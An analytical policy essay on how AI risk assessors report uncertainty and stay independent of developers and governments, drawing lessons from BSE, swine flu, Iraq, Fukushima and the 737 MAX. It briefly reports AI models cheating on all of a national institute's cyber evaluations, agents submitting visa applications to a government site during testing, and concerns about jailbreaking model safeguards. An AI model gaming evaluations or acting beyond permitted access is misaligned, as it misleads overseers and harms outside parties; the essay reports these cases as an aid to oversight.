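UK AISI found that AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This finding is a good candidate for the IPCC's method of reporting uncertainty.

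AI made a substantial difference in the study, too large to be easily explained by chance. The number of people who succeeded can't be worked out from this figure, because it fits both a rise from 1% to about 4.5% and a rise from 50% to about 82%. The interval covers only chance variation between participants, so it is not an overall confidence rating. It doesn't cover uncertainty about whether a protocol that looks feasible would work, or whether the result applies to newer models.

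The table separates the finding from the claims people might be tempted to infer from it. The ratings are illustrative and did not come from the institute.

| Claim about the frontier models of 2025 | Illustrative rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They raise a non-expert's chance of writing a feasible protocol | Very likely (90–100%) | A large effect that fits the models' high scores on written questions |
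| They multiply the odds by about three to eight | Medium confidence | One study with few published details |
| They raise a beginner's chance of completing the laboratory work | Limited evidence, low agreement | The main public trial found no clear overall benefit, while the institute reports successes without figures |
| They make a biological attack more likely | No rating from this study | The researchers did not study who would attempt one |

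Under the IPCC's rules, a likelihood such as the one in the first row implies high or very high confidence. An analyst who lacked that confidence would have to replace "very likely" with a confidence level. The third row has no confidence level because evidence and agreement are both too weak to support one.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to consider rating a cause separately from its effect. An assessor could be highly confident that releasing a dangerous pandemic virus would kill many people, but have little evidence on how much AI raises the chance of a release. Combining the two in one phrase, such as "AI poses a serious biological threat", would hide which half is uncertain. Separate ratings are longer and less striking to read, but an official can see from them that another laboratory trial would be more useful than another written test.

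### False precision or vague words?

In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and sceptics appointed to challenge the case gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%. Obama later complained that the figures had "disguised uncertainty" rather than giving him more useful information.

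He had a point, since "95%" looks like a measurement when it may be little more than a strong hunch. Even scientific bodies have this problem. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) argues that because the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two different kinds of statistics, those likelihoods express only how well the evidence fits a claim. The UK government says it uses words in intelligence reports to avoid false precision.

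But the advisers already disagreed about Abbottabad before they put numbers on their views. If they had all said "probably", Obama would have had no reason to ask why the bin Laden unit was so much surer than the deputy director. He needed an explanation of the gap, which a confidence statement from each adviser could have supplied.

Numbers also make it possible to check an adviser's record. Bin Laden was in the compound, but this is weak evidence of who judged best, because the outcome was only about 1.6 times as probable on the 95% estimate as on the 60% one. A long record is much stronger evidence. If an agency puts 200 events at about 20% each and 90 of them happen, it has badly underestimated their probability, which nobody could establish if it had only called each one a "serious possibility".

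The objection that numbers give false precision applies mainly to single figures. "Unlikely (20–35%)" implies no more knowledge than the word alone, and the reader doesn't have to look the word up in a table that most people seem to misread or ignore. Assessors should normally give both the word and the range, and state their confidence in a separate sentence. Some resistance is likely. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for likelihood and letters for source quality, but then discontinued the trial.

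Officials may demand an estimate even when the evidence doesn't support a range. Kent reports that when analysts said something was impossible to estimate, officials replied, "Why can't you; what are you paid for, anyway?" His colleagues supplied the figures but called them assumptions for planning, not estimates. They once overprinted the warning in red on the tables themselves, in case someone separated them from the text. Assessors of AI risk could do the same, because a figure like the expert panel's 21.5% is easy to paste into a minister's briefing without the researchers' warning that it is not a real-world frequency.

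## Why have past assessments missed real dangers or raised false alarms?

In February 1989 four British scientists reported to ministers on BSE, a new and fatal brain disease in cattle. They thought it "most unlikely" to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Over the next seven years ministers often repeated that the risk was unlikely but seldom mentioned the warning. In 1996 the government announced that ten young people had caught a fatal brain disease, probably from BSE.

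An official inquiry later reconstructed how this happened, and another examined why Britain was badly prepared for Covid-19. Official reviews have also examined two false alarms: the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate everyone against a flu that never spread, and the search for weapons that Iraq turned out not to have in 2003.

### BSE in Britain, 1986 to 1996

Government vets identified BSE in November 1986. By the end of 1987 they suspected that the cause was cattle feed made partly from animal remains, but nobody knew whether people could catch the disease from beef. In spring 1988 the government asked a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise.

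The working party relied heavily on an analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep have had for more than 200 years and that nobody has shown to harm people. It reasoned that if BSE was scrapie that had moved into cattle, it was probably harmless to people too. This argument was weak because a disease that has just moved into one new species might move into another. The inquiry later concluded that BSE probably did not come from scrapie at all.

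Southwood's group called the risk to people remote. It also warned that these diseases develop so slowly that complete reassurance might take a decade or more. Its report became the main scientific authority for government policy, and the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024) notes that all 16 of the inquiry's volumes refer to it.

The BSE Inquiry summarised ten years of official statements as three claims: there was no evidence that BSE could pass to people, it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and beef was safe to eat. The first was accurate for years but meant little, because if the human disease takes ten years to appear, there will be no cases in the first few years whether or not beef is infectious. The second repeated the working party's opinion but left out its warning, and the third went beyond anything the working party had established.

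New evidence did not change the message much. In May 1990 vets reported a similar disease in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE might spread to other species through food. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded to public alarm by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera.

The reassurance also weakened the precautions. In November 1989 the government banned cattle brain, spinal cord and some other organs from human food, going further than Southwood's group had recommended. But Phillips found that people applied such measures less rigorously because they believed there was no real danger. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat.

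A surveillance unit the government had set up in 1990 spotted the human cases, and the health secretary announced them on 20 March 1996. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. Phillips concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. The failure occurred when the government turned its assessment into public statements, which made a provisional opinion look like an established fact.

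The word "remote" may have added to the confusion. With 178 deaths in a population of about 58 million, the risk to any one person was about 1 in 300,000, which most people would call remote. But a government responsible for the whole population most needed to know a different probability, the chance that BSE could infect people at all.

### British pandemic planning before 2020

British planners took pandemics seriously but focused on influenza. It topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues note, and the government had a 2011 strategy for it. Officials expected outbreaks of other new diseases to stay small. In the 2017 register, they allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic flu, but only up to 100 from another emerging disease. The SARS outbreak of 2003 seemed to support this view. People with SARS were mostly infectious only after they fell ill,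 so health workers could find and isolate them, but Covid-19 also spread through people without symptoms.

Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examined the UK's pandemic plans in *Module 1 report* (2024). She received more than 200 witness statements and heard 68 witnesses (NHS Providers, 2024). She concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (quoted in the Western Standard).

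The government prepared for the wrong scenario. In the 2011 strategy, planners assumed that nobody could stop a flu pandemic from spreading, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and had little reason to practise stopping one. The news report *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (2024) describes Hallett's finding that no exercise before Covid-19 had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. The government virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

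Hallett also found that scientific advisers lacked the freedom to express differing views, and that ministers did too little to challenge the advice they received. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, "groupthink" often undermined that advice. Hallett wrote, as quoted by Civil Service World, that either nobody had thought about the gaps in the plans, or nobody had been able to persuade enough other people to deal with them. Outside experts and a wider set of scenarios help find gaps that nobody has thought of, but advisers who see a gap and can't persuade others to act need a protected way to put their dissent to ministers.

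She recommended both kinds of remedy. She said governments should assess a range of scenarios for each risk, rely less on a single reasonable worst case, and have "red teams" of outsiders regularly challenge their plans. They should also hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish the findings within three months and produce an action plan within six, Civil Service World reported. She also called for a new statutory body, independent of ministers, to examine how well prepared the country is.

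The government has acted on some of this. In autumn 2025 it ran a national exercise, Pegasus, based on a fictional outbreak of a non-flu virus. The main pandemic scenario in the 2026 risk register involves an unknown pathogen. Mengesha and colleagues report that in 2026 a red team challenged the National Capabilities Assessment for the first time. The government has made less progress on scenarios, since the register still rates a single reasonable worst case for each risk. In its first response, in January 2025, the government did not commit to creating the independent body.

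### The swine flu programme of 1976

When swine flu appeared in 1976, American health officials had in mind the failures of 1957 and 1968, when new strains of flu spread across the country before most people could get a vaccine. That January, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill, and one died after an overnight march. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a flu virus that normally infects pigs. It resembled the virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide, and hardly anyone under 50 was likely to be immune.

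Neustadt and Fineberg wrote *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) for the next administration's health secretary, who wanted to learn from the episode. By March, investigators had found 13 men at Fort Dix who had been ill and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. They had looked for similar cases nearby, at other army camps and abroad, and found no spread between people outside Fort Dix.

On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met. Most members seem to have put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but nobody stated a figure. Some may have applied the same figure twice, once to whether the virus would spread and again to whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. On that reading, the chance of another 1918 ranged from 1 in 2,500 (2% of 2%) to 1 in 25 (20% of 20%). Officials later estimated that a repeat would kill a million Americans, so the expected number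 of deaths ranged from 400 to 40,000. If the members had compared their figures, they would have had to discuss why they differed so much.

Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the warning moved up the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" in a memorandum. The health secretary, David Mathews, asked what the probability was, and an official told him it was unknown. Mathews concluded that he had to act. On 15 March, five days after the committee met, he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". When President Ford's advisers discussed the matter a week later, Theodore Cooper, the senior health official, declined to give a probability, though he once offered "one to 99", which could mean a 1% chance or anything from 1% to 99%.

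At the committee's meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question. His staff had already rejected stockpiling because a vaccine takes about two weeks to give protection, and with air travel the flu could cross the country before people were immune.

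But Sencer's memorandum also combined the decision to produce the vaccine with the decision to use it. Manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grow the vaccine within about two weeks, but the decision on whether to inject it could wait. Sencer presented the whole programme as "go or no go", and Ford's staff feared that someone would leak the memorandum if the president refused.

Ford did look for disagreement. On 24 March he met leading scientists at the White House, asked them to vote by a show of hands and then offered to see any doubters alone, but nobody came. Alexander was not invited. One expert at the meeting later said he regretted not telling the president to delay vaccination until the threat was real. On the afternoon of the meeting, Ford announced he would ask Congress for $135m to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

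Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had the injection. The pandemic never came, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme because of evidence that the vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. The CDC now estimates about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all. Vaccinating 200 million people, as Ford intended, would have caused about 2,000. That harm would have been hard to justify if the expected number of deaths from a pandemic like the one in 1918 was 400, but easily justified if it was 40,000. Officials could not have known the rate in March, although the head of the CDC's surveillance centre did expect some neurological complications. Nobody worked out what to do if a few such cases appeared and the pandemic did not.

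The alarm was defensible, since even a 2% chance of a pandemic is a good reason to make a vaccine. The government's mistake was to commit itself to vaccinating everyone without saying what would make it stop. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. Some sceptics in the states claimed they could have vaccinated people within two months of such an outbreak. Nobody tested that claim, and a fast-moving virus could have killed many people in the meantime.

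Officials looked at the programme again in June and July. But Ford had set no conditions in March for changing his mind, so he had no basis for doing so as long as his advisers told him that a pandemic was possible but could not say how likely it was.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. British assessments were broadly similar, and both governments cited the intelligence when arguing for the March 2003 invasion. Inspectors then searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

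Two official reports examined the mistake: Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) in Britain, and the 2005 report of an American commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

The analysts had good reasons for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had repeatedly deceived inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that its nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western agencies had believed. Butler found a tendency to overreact to such errors. Silberman and Robb found that American analysts had come to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. When inspectors or satellites found nothing, analysts could attribute this to Iraqi skill at hiding weapons, and by that reasoning no inspection could show that Iraq had none.

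Many of the reports also came from very few people. Almost everything American agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons factories came from one defector, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed on his claims. The Americans circulated nearly 100 reports based on them without properly checking whether he was reliable, and he turned out to have made the story up. Analysts also kept using a report from a second source, who appeared to confirm part of the story, after an American agency had labelled him a fabricator in May 2002. Silberman and Robb criticised the president's daily briefings for repeating such material until a handful of sources looked like many.

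As with BSE, the public version of the assessment had weaker caveats. In March 2002 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee called its intelligence on Iraqi weapons "sporadic and patchy". In September Tony Blair, the prime minister, wrote in the foreword to a public government dossier that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The Butler review said the dossier should not have included this claim without explaining what kind of weapon it meant. The analysts probably meant short-range battlefield weapons, not missiles that could reach other countries.

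In Washington, at least, officials were able to dissent. The CIA took some aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme, but experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were better suited to rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed in writing with the nuclear judgement, though the majority view prevailed. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found little. Butler was surprised that neither the analysts nor the policymakers then re-examined the quality of their intelligence.

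### What failed in each case

| Mechanism | BSE | UK pandemic planning | Swine flu | Iraqi weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or untested assumption | BSE would behave like scrapie | The next pandemic would be flu | A new strain would bring a pandemic | Iraq was hiding weapons |
| Overlapping evidence | Not a main cause | Not a main cause | Theories based on the same few pandemics | Many reports from few sources |
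| Missing or unclear probability | "Remote", with no figure | Very low impact assumed for diseases other than flu | Private estimates that nobody compared | "High confidence", with no agreed meaning |
| Dissent absent or ineffective | Not a main cause | Advisers lacked the freedom to disagree | Alexander's question went unanswered | Recorded, but outweighed |
| Caveats lost | "Remote" became "safe" | Not a main cause | "Possible" became "will" | "Patchy" became "beyond doubt" |
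| No effective review | The sick cat changed little | The 2011 plan became outdated | No conditions for stopping | Fruitless inspections prompted no rethink |

Officials missed real dangers and raised false alarms for much the same reasons. Dropping the caveats, for example, made BSE look harmless and Iraq look threatening. Telling assessors to be more cautious, or less alarmist, would therefore have helped in two of the four cases and done harm in the other two. Stating the main assumption, and what evidence would count against it, would probably have helped in all four.

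### Which failures have a counterpart in AI?

Of these past mistakes, relying on a few scenarios has the best-documented parallel in AI policy. Mengesha and colleagues find that policies to prevent AI disasters are based on relatively few specific threats, and that response plans mostly cover single threats or hand-picked scenarios. The American review process is narrower still, because it selects models by their hacking ability alone. British planners similarly prepared in detail for flu and expected outbreaks of other diseases to stay small. The parallel is only partial, because UK AISI tests models for biological risks and loss of control as well as hacking.

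AI assessors have also held on to an assumption for too long. After its July 2026 incident, UK AISI acknowledged that it had kept treating open internet access as an acceptable risk while models improved. The failure resembles those over BSE and Iraq, but it was much shorter, and the institute published its findings within months without waiting for a public inquiry.

Some sources on AI overlap too. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, repeats company test results. An assessor could easily count such results twice, as American analysts did with Curveball's stories, but there is no public evidence that a government has misjudged AI in this way. A single test can also mislead. UK AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a model with a high score may lack the skill the test was meant to measure.

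Officials still describe likelihood in words without saying what probability they mean, as the White House did in its December 2026 statement on AI discoveries in cryptography. Outside government, unlike in 1976, experts now publish their probabilities, but the figures differ enormously, which makes it difficult for ministers to use them.

It is harder to tell whether governments have dropped important caveats about AI. Phillips and Butler could compare what ministers said with what their advisers had written. Outsiders can't do this for the White House statement because no underlying assessment has been published. That secrecy could hide a dropped caveat, but it doesn't prove there was one.

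Groupthink across the whole field seems unlikely, because AI researchers disagree publicly even about whether a loss of control is plausible. It is a real possibility within smaller groups. For example, many of the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup. The officials who build the classified cyber benchmarks are also a small group, and outsiders can't check their work. It isn't publicly known whether they tolerate disagreement among themselves.

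The worst feature of the swine flu programme was that it took an irreversible measure against a danger that never came. Governments have not clearly done the same with AI so far. Their restrictions on AI models have been short and easy to undo, and those on Anthropic's models and on GPT-5.6 each lasted less than three weeks. The release of an open-weight model cannot be undone, because people who have downloaded it can keep it whatever the government later decides. Alexander's question is therefore most urgent before such a release: what evidence would change the plan, and what would the developer do instead?

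### What inquiries can't tell us

Governments set up inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so the causes that inquiries identify are hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 expert panels each reach a unanimous view, and 95 of them are right. Inquiries into the other five would find that nobody dissented, but this wouldn't show that unanimity led to the errors, because nobody dissented in the 95 successful panels either. To find out whether dissent helps, researchers would have to check whether panels that disagreed were right more often than unanimous ones. None of the five reviews discussed here made this comparison, and it would be difficult to make because few people keep good records of assessments that turned out well.

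Hindsight can also distort judgements of past assessments. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who were told how an unfamiliar historical event ended thought that outcome had been more likely than people who hadn't been told, and they mostly failed to notice the effect on their judgement. Hallett knew that a coronavirus had caused the pandemic when she reviewed the planners' work. In 2015 a coronavirus was one of several possible causes of a future pandemic, and flu was a sensible first choice. But her criticism doesn't depend entirely on hindsight, because practice at mass testing and contact tracing would have been useful against many other diseases.

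Even the 2% to 20% range for swine flu comes from interviews that Neustadt and Fineberg held after the pandemic failed to appear. Experts who remembered having doubts may have had fewer in March 1976, when they all raised their hands. Neustadt and Fineberg acknowledge that they were choosing among imperfect memories with the benefit of hindsight. The expected death tolls calculated from that range depend on the same memories.

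A danger that people avert may leave almost no evidence that it was real. Engineers spent years before 2000 fixing computers that stored only the last two digits of the year, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the alarm was false. Countries that had done much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money spent on repairs was wasted. But many of those countries relied less on computers, and they could use software that others had already fixed.

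When AI assessment succeeds, the public will often see only an uneventful launch, because testers found a weakness and the developer repaired it before release. OpenAI gave outsiders an unusual view of this work by listing some of the vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6, but the list doesn't show what would have happened without the repairs. Reports of near misses would provide more evidence, but most of the countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined lack stable arrangements for collecting them.

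People can also overcorrect for past failures. The officials who pressed for mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976 remembered that vaccines had arrived late in the 1957 and 1968 pandemics, and the analysts who overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002 remembered underestimating them in 1991. An AI assessor who had studied only BSE would be inclined to expect every risk called "remote" to prove real, while one who had studied only swine flu might dismiss a real warning as a false alarm. Assessors would learn more from a dated record of every important judgement, with its assumptions and probabilities, which reviewers could check a few years later whether or not anything had gone wrong.

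## Can assessors stay independent of the companies they test and the governments they serve?

A dated record of judgements is useful only if assessors feel free to write down what they think. An AI assessor depends on companies for the models it tests, and on politicians for its budget, its director's job and often its permission to publish. Either dependence can distort findings even if no one falsifies a result.

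Regulatory capture is the usual name for what happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek out regulation and shape it to their own advantage, offering politicians votes and money in return. But capture doesn't require a deal. The legal scholar James Kwak has described "cultural capture", in which officials adopt an industry's views because they respect its experts, share their background and meet them constantly. Honest assessors can come to depend on an industry through four channels:

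- information, because the company knows most about its product and decides what to report;
- staff, because people with the right skills have often worked for the industry or hope to;
- access, because an assessor who upsets a company may see less of its next product;
- shared assumptions, because both sides learn to measure the same things and overlook the same things.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

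On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant from the electricity grid. The reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea. Within an hour, a tsunami around 14 metres high swept over the site and flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

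The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between posts every few years, too quickly to become experts in reactor safety, and some retired to jobs at power companies. The commission concluded that NISA's lack of expertise had contributed to its capture.

From 2002 TEPCO assumed that a tsunami at the plant would not exceed 5.7 metres. The figure came from a method developed by a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Power companies funded the committee and employed many of its members. In 2008 TEPCO's staff received a new calculation of up to 15.7 metres, but managers put off acting and asked the society to study the question. TEPCO reported the higher figure to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

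Earlier disclosure might not have been enough. The commission found that NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this, but gave no specific instructions.

The clearest example of shared assumptions is from the early 1990s, when a second official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, told the power companies that they need not prepare for a long blackout because one was so unlikely. It then asked the companies to write the justification. Both sides had reasons not to tighten the rules. They had long assured the public that the plants were safe, and some local residents were suing to close them. A stricter rule would have seemed to support the residents' case.

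Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that this excused the individuals who had made the decisions. Blaming culture also makes the failure seem more peculiar to Japan than it was.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee published their investigation in September 2020.

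The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but the law lets it delegate many of the checks to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this scheme, and an FAA office of a few dozen staff oversaw them. Boeing paid these "authorised representatives", although they were supposed to act for the FAA.

Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if such training proved necessary. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more checks and training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system.

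Important information about MCAS never reached the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, whereas safety guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four. He considered the result catastrophic. The House investigators found that authorised representatives knew about the test, but that nobody told the FAA. In 2016 FAA officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, not knowing that Boeing was making the software more powerful.

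The FAA had strong legal powers and skilled engineers, but its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against those engineers. For example, managers overruled specialists who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency, which had already warned pilots, let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and a second MAX crashed three months after the estimate.

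Delegation still has defenders. In January 2020 an expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary judged the FAA's system effective and recommended improving it rather than replacing it. But the House investigators took the MAX's compliance with the FAA's rules as evidence that the system itself was flawed.

### How AI assessors come to depend on developers

Government testers can run their own experiments on an AI model, but they rely on the developer to report troubling results from the company's own tests. During testing between May and August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to a New York Times story that MeriTalk (2026) summarised in October. Government testers studying the same model in a sealed laboratory would not have learned of this unless the company or the State Department told them.

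People move between developers and assessors in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, joined Anthropic in 2025. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, used to work at OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, the CAISI adviser who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Testers who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to offend it, and this may affect their judgement without their noticing. These career moves don't show that any of the three is biased, and Christiano has publicly warned about an AI takeover, which one would not expect from someone protecting an AI company.

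Companies can also influence assessors by controlling their access. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit what independent evaluation firms see, or stop using them. Government testers also need companies' agreement, though an American company that shuts them out has to worry about export controls. There is no public evidence that a government tester has softened a finding to keep its access, but such evidence would be hard to find because outsiders see only the published version.

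Assessors and companies also develop methods together. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research, and says it helps companies develop voluntary standards. Its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The leading developers' own safety policies emphasise much the same dangers. Two groups that work from the same list will tend to miss the same things, even though these dangers may well be the right ones to start with. Japan's regulators and power companies both missed the risk of a long blackout in this way.

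Tests from outside the industry reduce this problem. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a Chinese model, used a benchmark of 41 hacking tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. The two institutes disclosed that their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability came from this benchmark alone, so readers could see how narrow the evidence was.

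Aviation regulators certify aircraft, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI certifies that an AI model is safe. Companies can still use contact with government as reassurance. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that when the US government objected to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said it had received explicit approval to release the model.

### The case for working closely with industry

Assessing companies without their help would be expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8bn to stop delegating work to companies. AI assessors have a similar problem because most of the people who know how to train and test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Transformer describes CAISI's small staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and cites Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, as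 its example.

The Fukushima accident supports hiring from industry, because the generalists at NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, were poorly equipped to challenge the calculations of TEPCO, the plant's operator. Someone who has built frontier models knows which tests a developer has probably run and can ask about results missing from its safety documents. Hiring such people makes an assessor less dependent on companies for information, but more likely to share their assumptions. For AI the trade-off is probably worthwhile, because an assessor without the skills to test a model has little choice but to accept the developer's account.

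The argument does not extend to letting companies do the checking. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted using independent firms to examine their safety practices. Like Boeing's authorised representatives, these firms depend on the company they check, but they do not act for the government. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in the Associated Press article what role government testing would have if companies relied on their own evaluators.

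### CAISI's record in 2026

CAISI's dependence on politicians became easier to see in 2026, although several of the most serious reports rest on unnamed sources.

| Month | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the director's job after four days, and Chris Fall replaces him | Fall's appointment is official, but the reason for Burns's removal comes from unnamed sources |
| May | The Commerce Department removes web text about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | A change to a public website, with no explanation |
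| June | Administration officials tell CAISI to pause its public reports | Unnamed sources |
| July | Fall resigns after about three months | Confirmed by the Commerce Department |
| October | The White House plans to bring in three senior officials from the centre | An unnamed White House official |
| November | News emerges that officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

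Reports conflict over how Burns was removed. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account from unnamed sources, who said the Commerce Department chose Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. A department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

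If Burns was removed because he used to work at Anthropic, the government could present the decision as a precaution against industry influence. But Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. A general rule about hiring from developers would protect an assessor's independence, but removing one person because the government is in a dispute with his former employer would make the assessor more political.

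The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure on 20 July. An unnamed official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was also running it.

The pause in publication was only partial. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the pause was meant to last while the government implemented its new executive order, and that testing would continue internally. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) published its own assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and that GLM-5.2's biological safeguards were weaker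 than those of the American models used for comparison. The joint study of Kimi K3 appeared six days later.

Both reports were about Chinese models, so the administration seems to have let some findings about foreign competitors be published while holding back those about American companies. There may be good reasons for secrecy about an unreleased American model, but the public now has little information from the US government's main AI testers about the products Americans are most likely to use.

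Members of both parties objected. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the leadership changes and the block on reports. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship in foreign models.

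Little has appeared since. In late November the GLM-5.2 assessment from July was still the newest item on the centre's home page.

The centre formally reports to the head of NIST, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a news website, that two White House officials were invited to help manage it. An unnamed Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about six months earlier. Under the October plan, three of the centre's senior officials would report to them.

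### Who decided on Mythos and Fable?

CAISI's formal position gave it little say in the most important American decision on AI in 2026. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worried that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government imposed export controls the next evening. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department included CAISI, signed the letter imposing them.

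CAISI's own test of the model seems to have had little effect on the outcome. According to Transformer, those who competed to influence the decision included Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and technology investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

People close to the administration complained about Anthropic's attitude as well as its safeguards. One told Axios that if the company could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change in attitude might be enough to settle the dispute. These people were unnamed and on one side of it, so they may have exaggerated how much personalities mattered. But the technical case was also in doubt. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar said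 many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted.

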